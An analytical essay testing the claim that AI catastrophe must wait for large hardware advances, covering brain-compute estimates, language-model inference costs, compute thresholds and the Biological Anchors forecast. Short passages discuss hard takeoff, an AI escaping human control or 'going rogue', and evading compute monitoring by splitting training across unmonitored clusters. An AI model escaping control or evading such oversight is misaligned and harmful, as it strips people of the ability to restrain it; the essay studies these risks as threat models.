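# Whether AI catastrophe must wait for large advances in computing hardware

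## The argument and its steps

The hardware precondition is the claim that a large and visible advance in computing hardware must come before any AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by artificial intelligence. Anyone who accepts the claim can treat the risk as low until there is a sign of such an advance, such as much faster chips or a huge growth in the number of data centers. If the claim is false, existing machines might be enough to cause a catastrophe once somebody finds the right software.

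In full, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI catastrophe requires AI of at least some level of capability.
2. That capability requires some minimum amount of compute, meaning calculation.
3. The minimum lies far above the compute that exists.
4. Better software cannot close the gap.
5. People would see the hardware growth that could close it.
6. So the risk of an AI catastrophe is low until people see that growth.

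Premise 1 has little content until someone names the capability, and the minimum in premise 2 depends on that choice. Premise 3 compares two quantities, so numbers can settle it, at least roughly. Premise 4 is a forecast about research. Better software lowers the minimum, so a defender has to believe it will stop falling before it reaches the hardware people already own. Premise 5 is about the people watching rather than the machines. The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it can be no more certain than all five together.

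Regulators rely on something similar when they set a compute threshold, an amount of compute below which they presume a system harmless or exempt it from a rule. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, a threshold on training works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and the models that people can train below the threshold stay harmless. These conditions closely resemble premises 5 and 4. But regulators set the threshold near the largest training runs of the day, while a believer in the hardware precondition sets it above everything that exists.

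An older argument uses hardware progress as a reason to expect human-level AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) attributes it to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge, among others. According to this argument, exponential progress will make processing power beyond that of the human brain cheap within a few decades, and the software will probably follow within two more decades, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used similar reasoning to argue for superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. These writers treat hardware as roughly sufficient for AI, whereas the hardware precondition makes it necessary, and a person can hold either claim without the other.

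### Compute and its units

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers such as 3.1 and 2.7. Multiplying two tables, each with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, takes about two billion FLOP by the schoolbook method. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the total amount of calculation in a training run, measured in FLOP, from the speed of the hardware, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s multiplies the two tables in two millionths of a second.

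The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a former US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). These thresholds differ by one order of magnitude, which is a factor of ten. An increase of that size takes a little over three doublings of training compute, and an increase of three orders of magnitude takes ten.

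Training compute is all the computation used to produce a model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes data preparation and later fine-tuning as well as the main run. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at full speed. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of capacity, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). At that rate, the chips would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold.

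Inference compute is the computation needed to run the trained model. Suppose the model uses 10¹² FLOP per word and writes ten words a second, so one copy needs 10¹³ FLOP/s. Utilization is lower than in training, and the same company says it is often in the single digits. Even at 5 percent, the 10,000 chips deliver 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough for 50,000 copies at once. These inputs are invented, but a cluster big enough to train a model in a few months can usually run a great many copies of it.

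So premise 2 involves two minimums, one for training a dangerous AI and one for running it, and a defender has to say which is out of reach. Each minimum also depends on how much compute is spent on the other task, because a developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it calculate for longer. For this reason, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests estimating capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. On that measure, a model with modest training can make up some of the difference when it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as one reason fixed thresholds erode, along with the steady fall in the compute needed for any given level of performance.

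### Three things "hardware advance" can mean

"Large advances in computing hardware" can mean better chips, more chips, or a new physical basis for computing. The strength of the premises depends on which meaning is used.

The first kind of hardware advance is better chips, meaning chips that do more calculation per dollar or per unit of energy. These advances have become harder. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Hennessy (2026) points to the lengthening time between chip generations and to the industry's shared roadmap, which its makers gave up as too hard after 25 years. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers goes much further in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), arguing that graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. On this account, manufacturers have since relied on one-off features, such as faster memory and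 arithmetic on shorter numbers, which are now used up. Each further step in AI performance needs exponentially more resources, and better chips no longer offset that increase, so Dettmers expected scaling to last only one or perhaps two more years.

If that is right, premise 3 looks secure, since a gap that exists now will be slow to close. But premise 5 then matters little. Dettmers does not advise anyone to wait for a visible advance, because on this view none is coming and superintelligence is a fantasy. The same essay also raises a problem for premise 4. Dettmers observes that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai reach frontier performance without many resources, and warns that expensive hardware could become a liability if software research outpaces it.

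Dan Fu, who leads a research team at Together AI, answered the idea of a hardware wall that same month. Together AI's summary bases his reply on the low utilization figures above and on clusters of more than 100,000 new chips that had not yet produced the models people use. Raising utilization from 20 percent to 100 percent would give only a factor of five, so Fu's promised "next order of magnitude" needs something else as well. One candidate is training with four-bit numbers, which Dettmers counts as a gain already used and Fu counts as one still to come. They may both be right, since a chip can support a kind of arithmetic before anyone has learned to train well with it. In that case, some of the next gain would come from better software on chips already installed.

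Premise 5 is most plausible if the advance consists of more chips, and so of factories, power stations and data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why: large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips in a big, power-hungry data center, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips. *Limits of Superintelligence* (2016) argued that with the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, the amount of machine intelligence per unit of energy had become roughly fixed, so industrial output would set the pace of AI.

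Premise 3 is weaker here, though. Building more of an existing product takes money and time but no discovery, and the stock grows every year. Someone watching for a dramatic advance would see a long series of construction projects, with no sign of which one crossed the threshold. The buildup might also go unnoticed. *The Closing Window* describes how developers might spread a single large training run over many small, unmonitored clusters, so that no one site would stand out despite the large total.

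A new physical basis would mean replacing today's silicon electronics with something like optical or quantum computing. The change would be hard to miss, since even the fin-shaped transistor, a much smaller change, took about ten years to get from basic physics into mainstream chips. But to make this kind of advance a precondition, a defender of the argument must hold that no feasible number of ordinary chips would be enough, which is a very strong version of premise 3. Some estimates based on the brain are strong evidence against it. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, puts a 75 percent probability on a single high-end gaming processor being able to run a human-level AI, after some years of work on the algorithm.

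Premises 3 and 5 support the conclusion only if both are true of the same kind of advance, and readers can easily switch between these meanings without noticing. Premise 3, "we would need far better hardware," sounds right to someone thinking about the slowdown in chips. Premise 5, "we would notice," sounds right to someone picturing a quantum computer or a thousand new data centers.

### An exchange from 2010

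An early, informal version of the dispute is in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The post was about whether extravagant claims by people worried about AI were putting off potential allies. In the comments, one person collected reasons for doubting a "hard takeoff", a rise in an AI's abilities so fast that it escapes human control.

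The commenter was "pretty sure" that takeoff would require doubling and quadrupling the hardware repeatedly, and that an AI could not manage it just by rewriting its own software. The commenter concluded that not giving the machine a credit card would be an effective safeguard. The commenter added that chips improve only as fast as people can build extremely precise factories, so clever ideas would not speed this up much, and that a machine with new hardware would still need time to read and learn. This argument combines premise 4 with a very local version of premise 5, in which the people paying for the hardware would be the ones to notice its growth.

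The reply posed a dilemma. If hardware is the main thing holding AI back, AI might come fairly soon, because hardware was improving quickly in 2010. If software is the obstacle, which the reply called the majority view, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the right program, and computers will be well past the minimum AI needs by the time they find it. The first such AI could then run very fast or in many copies, or else its early code would be inefficient and leave plenty of room for savings. The reply found it hard to defend the view that AI will take a long time to arrive, while hardware advances toward its physical limits, and still be tightly constrained by hardware long after it arrives.

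Sandberg set out the same reasoning that October in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), after giving a talk on it with Carl Shulman. Sandberg expects an early AI to run near the limit of what its makers can afford, so further growth has to wait for more machines. A late AI would have a hardware overhang, meaning enough existing hardware for far more capable AI once the software exists. A few months later, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, wrote that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware already available to the first AIs may run them far faster than a human thinks (Salamon 2011).

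The dilemma is a good one, but it assumes that delay produces an overhang, which happens only if hardware keeps improving during the delay and ends up above the minimum AI needs. Someone who thinks that chips have stalled, as Dettmers does, or that the minimum is enormous, can consistently expect AI to be both late and short of hardware. But defending the intuition about takeoff that "hardware must advance first" then requires saying how much compute an AI needs and how fast the supply is growing.

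The commenter instead described an AI modeled on the brain, with hardware modules for neurons and a fairly short program to wire them up. In this account, human designers would need at least a few decades to find that program. The delay is therefore in the software, which is where the reply said an overhang comes from.

Two days after the original comment, the commenter added a note to it. A hard takeoff still seemed unlikely, but the commenter had overlooked how much a small change in software might do. Reducing the maximum number of inputs to each artificial neuron from eight to seven, for instance, might unexpectedly improve performance by several orders of magnitude, simply by stopping the machine from wasting effort. The note gave a 10 percent chance that the first takeoff would be hard and a 30 percent chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen would be. It then allowed 10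 percent for a hard takeoff happening without adequate safeguards, and another 10 percent for an unguarded one going rogue:

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent.

The commenter called that chance of disaster "completely unacceptable".

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are less certain than the result suggests. If each of 24 takeoffs had an independent 10 percent chance of being hard, the chance of at least one hard takeoff would be 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92 percent. A figure of 30 percent requires takeoffs to be so alike that a soft first one lowers the chance for each later one to about 1 percent. The commenter may well have believed that, but did not say so in the note. The commenter also gave no reasons for the two later figures, and raising both to 30 percent would make the answer 2.7 percent, nine times as high. The estimate also leaves out any slow disaster in which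 people buy the hardware themselves because the AI is useful to them, which a rule about credit cards would not prevent.

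## How much computing it takes to run a human-level AI

Premise 3 is that the minimum compute for a dangerous AI is far above what exists, so testing it requires an estimate of that minimum. Most attempts start from the human brain, because it is known to do the full range of human intellectual work. They try to estimate the human-equivalent, which is the compute needed to run one AI that does the intellectual work of one person at the same speed. This doesn't include the compute needed to train that AI, which is probably much larger.

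### Counting operations in the brain

Neurons, the brain's signaling cells, send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike passes from one neuron to the next at a junction, the synapse. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, which sets how far an arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron toward firing or away from it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, builds its main estimate by counting these events:

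FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Many older estimates assumed around 100, but the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of even 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

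The simplest answer for the last input is one operation per spike, in which the computer adds the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows for up to 100, since a real synapse may do more than add a weight. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for instance, budgeted 40 operations just for how a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds.

| | Low inputs | High inputs |
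|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Half of the four orders of magnitude between the columns comes from the last input, which neuroscientists understand least. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. In 2020 a chip with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could already perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than even the higher column's total.

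Many other people have done this multiplication, with results from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, but their rough agreement is weak evidence because they all assume that spikes through synapses are what matters. If a lot of the computing happens inside the cells, all the estimates are too low. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that most of the brain's computation is probably visible as information passing between synapses, but neuroscience can't yet confirm this. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and their connections were mapped by 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

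Some estimates are much larger, such as 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the brain and 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. These estimates are for copying the brain's biology, which could take far more computing than doing its work. Physics gives a rough upper limit on the computing needed for that work. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 1.6 × 10²² bits per second. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, but considers it unlikely that doing the brain's work requires more computing than this limit.

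### The case for one gaming processor

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the source of the 75 percent figure given earlier, starts from Carlsmith's count and lowers it. Byrnes uses 10¹⁴ synapses rather than 10¹⁵, having traced the larger number to an unexplained figure in a talk and generous rounding. With one operation per spike, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The RTX 4090, a gaming processor Nvidia was selling at the time, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

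Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound because it doesn't account for how much good programming could reduce the computing needed. Someone who understood how the brain learns could program the same method directly on a chip, without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication takes thousands of times longer. In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfect software copy of the console run at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, yet people in the 1990s played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs using imperfect copies.

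Byrnes guesses that this kind of saving cuts the computing required by a factor of 100, and admits that he gives no justification for the number. The saving matters mostly if the other inputs to the estimate are high. With all of Carlsmith's high inputs, a factor of 100 brings the requirement down to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 12 of the gaming processors.

A machine also has to store what the mind knows and retrieve it fast enough. Byrnes estimates that an adult's learned information comes to at most 10 gigabytes, roughly 100 billion bits, or one bit for every thousand synapses. The estimate starts from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and Byrnes supposes that they would compress to 100 gigabytes. Byrnes then guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person,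 so a person's share is one gigabyte. About a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to store that kind of knowledge, so Byrnes multiplies by ten to get the total. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

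One commenter objected that the argument is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language ability requires. Another brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized 9,000 books nearly word for word. Byrnes estimated that those books alone would take about 3 gigabytes, and in June 2024 he raised his upper limit for human memory to 100 gigabytes. He also conceded that he had not carefully distinguished useful information from storage capacity. A learner may need room for a huge number of tentative hypotheses, almost all of them false, until it has the evidence to pick out the good ones.

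Byrnes left the probabilities unchanged, saying they already left enough room for error. He seems to take the first correction a little too lightly. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold ten gigabytes but not 100. The rest could be stored in the PC's ordinary memory, which is much slower to access. That might work, since a person doesn't use most of their knowledge in any given thought, but it depends on how the future algorithm is organized.

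Byrnes also lists ways in which the estimate could be too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, make up for it with brute force, and still haven't found it several years later. Another is that the memory argument is confused and the estimate should be based on the number of synapses, in which case the AI needs 10 to 100 terabytes.

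### Sparse activity and memory traffic

Jacob Cannell holds something close to that last view. He accepts the count of operations. *Brain Efficiency*, his essay comparing brains with the chips of 2021, estimates about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses at around 0.5 spikes per second, which again gives 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. The disagreement is about what a graphics processor (GPU) needs in order to do the same work, and Cannell set out most of it in comments on Byrnes's post.

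A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, using every entry. The brain is sparse, because each neuron connects to few of the others and few neurons fire at any moment. A GPU simulating the brain as a dense table would spend nearly all its time multiplying by zero. Cannell assumes ten table entries for each real synapse and 100 updates per second, so 10¹⁴ useful operations per second require 10¹⁷ actual ones.

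Memory bandwidth is a more serious limit. A synapse in the brain stores and applies its weight in the same place, but a GPU has to fetch each weight from separate memory chips. When it runs a single mind, it uses each fetched weight for only one multiplication. At one byte per weight, 10¹⁴ operations per second therefore require 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and the RTX 4090 supplies 10¹². Cannell concludes that one brain-sized model would need 100 of these cards, however fast their arithmetic.

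The weights also have to fit in memory. At about five bits per synapse, 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses hold 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, which by the estimate in *Brain Efficiency* would fill roughly 1,000 GPUs. Another commenter on Byrnes's post, using different inputs, calculated that 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips could handle the arithmetic for a brain at full speed, but that the weights would take up 68 terabytes, which is 850 chips at 80 gigabytes each.

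Byrnes thinks a human-equivalent AI could run on one GPU, while Cannell argues it would need about 1,000. But Cannell adds that those 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of the brain-sized circuit in parallel, because each weight, once fetched, can be used by every copy. The average would then again be about one GPU per copy. Even Cannell's higher figure gives little support to the claim that AI catastrophe must wait for large advances in hardware, since 1,000 GPUs is one percent of the 100,000-chip clusters that Together AI described in 2025.

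Byrnes's main answer is that the number of synapses need not equal the amount of information. Cannell replies that fast circuits are never compact. A program can save time by keeping a large table of ready-made answers, and on this view the brain uses extra synapses to reduce the number of operations it needs. Byrnes tested this idea against GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly and so should need far more operations per thought. He counted one forward and one backward pass through the model as a "thought" and got 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, compared with 3 × 10¹² for a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds. Cannell recalculated, using 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, and judged the two about equal. The comparison is very loose, since nobody knows what a pass through GPT-3 corresponds to in a person, but neither version shows the brain using far fewer operations.

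Cannell explains the brain's size as an aid to learning, since a bigger network can reach the same ability from much less experience. If so, a trained AI could perhaps do without most of the extra size, unless it has to keep learning while it works. Byrnes believes that a real human-level AI must keep learning, though he guesses that this kind of learning takes up less than one percent of the brain's activity. The disagreement over whether such an AI needs one GPU or a thousand therefore depends largely on how much hardware continual learning requires, which no one has yet measured in a human-level system.

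### The dispute over energy

Cannell's best-known claim in *Brain Efficiency* is that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the physical limit on energy efficiency for a machine of its size. If so, chips would match the brain's efficiency only near the end of Moore's law and could not improve much afterward. Cannell's main reasons are that handling a bit reliably takes about 50 times the Landauer minimum, that multiplying two numbers with eight-bit precision the way a synapse does takes around 100,000 charged particles, and that the wiring loses energy along its whole length.

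*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, disputes all three. Physics allows a machine to recover most of the energy that represents a bit, so even a very reliable bit need use up only the minimum. A digital multiplication could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method takes about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, the only kind that people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

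In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel invited serious checks of the technical claims in a post titled *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whose views Cannell had been attacking, asked there how the brain could be anywhere near the limit when one spike at one synapse takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell must then pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that precise analog arithmetic needs many particles. Yudkowsky did not think this explained the redundancy. The physicist Jess Riedel had also thought, earlier, that the brain's computation was very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020).

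Who is right about energy efficiency makes little difference to how much compute an AI needs. Energy efficiency determines how much energy each operation uses, while the hardware precondition concerns how many operations a mind requires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes disputed Cannell's figures for wiring but said he didn't think the disagreement directly mattered for AI risk. He reasoned that an AI using 1,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. Cannell largely agreed and said the supply of GPUs was by far the tighter limit at the time.

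### Why the brain gives a maximum and not a minimum

If the brain does its work with the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then 10¹⁵ is enough for some program to do the same, but a better program might need far less. Carlsmith compares this to estimating the bricks needed for a new bridge by counting those in an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but the minimum is still unknown because the builders may have wasted most of them.

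Outperforming people at a task can take far less computing than a human brain does, as chess shows. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Byrnes quotes, pointed out in 2018 that playing chess far better than any human takes a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes's rough check supports this, since a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. People surely use their brains more effectively for science than for chess, but Christiano thought it unclear how much more effectively. He could imagine a mind no smarter than a crow outdoing people at research if its design suited the work.

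A true lower bound has to come from what the task requires. Yudkowsky remarked that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level thought onto a 286, a computer chip from 1982. A critic replied that handling live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is already more than a 286 can do. Byrnes adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, too little for what a person knows about the world. Both objections to the 286 are sound, but the minimum they imply is still many orders of magnitude below the brain.

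The estimate may also work as a minimum for an AI that has to match people at everything. Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources, though Carlsmith did not look into this. If he is right, such an AI would need about as much compute as a brain. But premise 1 concerns a dangerous AI, which may not need every human skill.

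A better defense of the precondition is that Byrnes's maximum holds only for the right software. Nobody has that software, and the first human-level AI might be so inefficient that it barely runs on the largest cluster in the world. When Byrnes wrote, 108 people had answered a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about how much computing an AI on a par with humans would need. Their median answer was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his maximum, even though the question was about the computing needed five years after the first such AI. Byrnes suspects that they were assuming no important improvements in algorithms. He also notes that a huge and clumsy language model might pass their test, which was easier than his own test of doing science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

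Byrnes doubts that the first such system has to be huge. Researchers run many more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so they could easily find an efficient method on a small one. That is plausible but far from certain, and his own main doubt, the missing principle, counts against it. Either way, the defender is now making a different argument. If the brain's own method would run on hardware that people already have, the remaining obstacle to human-level AI is software. Premise 3 is then true only as long as programmers fail to overcome that obstacle, so it depends on premise 4.

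### What running a language model takes

Estimating how much computing an existing model needs requires no neuroscience. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), GPT-3 performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of its 175 billion parameters, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At ten tokens per second, which is faster than most people talk, it needs 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, and about 4 percent of what an RTX 4090 can do.

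Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic, much as Cannell would predict. Even compressed to 100 gigabytes, GPT-3 would need five of these cards to hold it, and the hardware has to fetch every parameter again for each new token. Generating ten tokens per second therefore means moving 1,000 gigabytes per second, which is all that one card's memory can deliver, while 96 percent of that card's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Serving many users at once reduces this waste. With 20 conversations running side by side, the hardware can use each fetched parameter for all of them and produce nearly 20 times as many tokens.

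Developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them exactly. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory they need. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters that used 50 billion of them for each token would need 10¹¹ FLOP per token, less than a third as much as GPT-3, but it would take up a terabyte of memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At 50 tokens per second, one copy would perform 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, still below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Letting the model reason for longer before it answers increases the total computation but not the computation per second, unless it makes many attempts in parallel.

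These numbers are consistent with two explanations of why language models fall short of people in some kinds of work. The models may be too small, in which case a human-level AI will need more hardware than they do, possibly a great deal more. Or their designs may lack certain ideas, as Byrnes believes, in which case the chips that run them today could run something much more capable.

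## How much computing it takes to train one

Estimates of the computing needed to train an AI support the hardware precondition better than estimates of the computing needed to run one. The hardware-based forecasts of Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others mostly left out training, and tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, thought these forecasters had underestimated how hard it is to find the right program once the computer exists. In 2020 she circulated a draft report that tried to estimate how much computing training would take, using a method now known as Biological Anchors. In her post introducing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the numbers as "very much in flux".

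### Six biological comparisons

Cotra's report estimates the compute needed to train a single model that would be transformative if people ran many copies of it. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. An AI could be dangerous without being that useful, so the estimate is not quite the one required for premise 2.

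The main calculation starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Cotra multiplied this by ten. She reasoned that things people design are often a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than things that evolved, but that a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which lowers the estimate by one order of magnitude. A neural network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a walk-through of the report. That is thousands of times as many as GPT-3 has.

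Larger models need more training examples. Cotra estimated how many from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of earlier training runs. The total is then:

training FLOP = FLOP/s of the model × seconds per example × number of examples

Alexander gives the result as 10³⁰ FLOP for each second that an example lasts, which implies about 10¹⁴ examples.

Cotra calls the length of an example the effective horizon length, meaning how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked at once. A model learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and a student may work for an hour on a math problem before checking the answer. In evolution, it takes most of a lifetime to tell whether an animal reproduces.

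Cotra didn't know which length was right for transformative AI, so she used three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 30 seconds, nine hours and one year. Multiplying these midpoints, in seconds, by 10³⁰ gives 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, lists medians within about a factor of three of these in its guide to the report.

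Three other anchors start from different biological quantities. The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does while growing up, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. This was only about ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The evolution anchor is the computing done by every animal with neurons that has ever lived. Alexander's version multiplies 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment by 10⁵ FLOP/s each, roughly the brainpower of a nematode worm, and by 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor is the computing needed to train a model that does as much computing per second as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and learns from very long examples.

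| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

These figures are from Epoch AI. Alexander gives the short-horizon anchor 20 percent and the long-horizon anchor 15 percent. The remaining 10 percent is for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. Each median comes from a wide distribution, and the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

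Cotra adjusted the lifetime anchor's median upward to 10,000 times the raw count, and still gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent. She told Filan that machine learning models had always needed longer than people to learn the same task. She also thought that somebody would very probably have trained a transformative model already if it cost only $1 million, and that the odds would be about even if it cost $30 billion.

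### From FLOP to a date

The medium-horizon anchor has the highest probability, so it makes a good example. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- The price of compute halves every two and a half years.
- Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years.
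- The largest training budget reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it hits 1 percent of the largest economy's annual output.

By 2045 the price of computing has halved ten times, so a dollar buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. The budget would have reached $1 trillion, but the spending ceiling limits it to about $400 billion, assuming that a $20 trillion economy grows by 3 percent a year. This budget buys 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. If better algorithms also halve the computing required every two and a half years, the requirement has fallen by a factor of 1,000, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, and a transformative model becomes affordable in about 2045.

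Cotra combined all the anchors and estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and a 78 percent chance by 2100.

The medium-horizon requirement was more than 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. In the worked example, cheaper computing closes only three of those orders of magnitude. Better algorithms close another three, and the other five or six come from spending more than the roughly $1 million that the most expensive training runs cost around 2020. The size of the gap is therefore weaker support for premise 3 than it first appears.

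### What went wrong with the forecast

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. By then most forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a person can, ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a median in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Alexander wanted to know which of the report's inputs had made its median so late.

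He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close. She left out the growing length of training runs, but her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to rise by about 30 percent a year, and it rose by about 200 percent, so each year the same performance took about a third as much compute as the year before.

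Together, these errors produced a forecast that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, the forecast rate compounds to a factor of about 600, and the actual rate to about 140,000. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimize for a task nobody has achieved. Alexander thinks the study was a poor guide because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements in image recognition. Even the study's rate, about 70 percent a year, would have been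 much too low.

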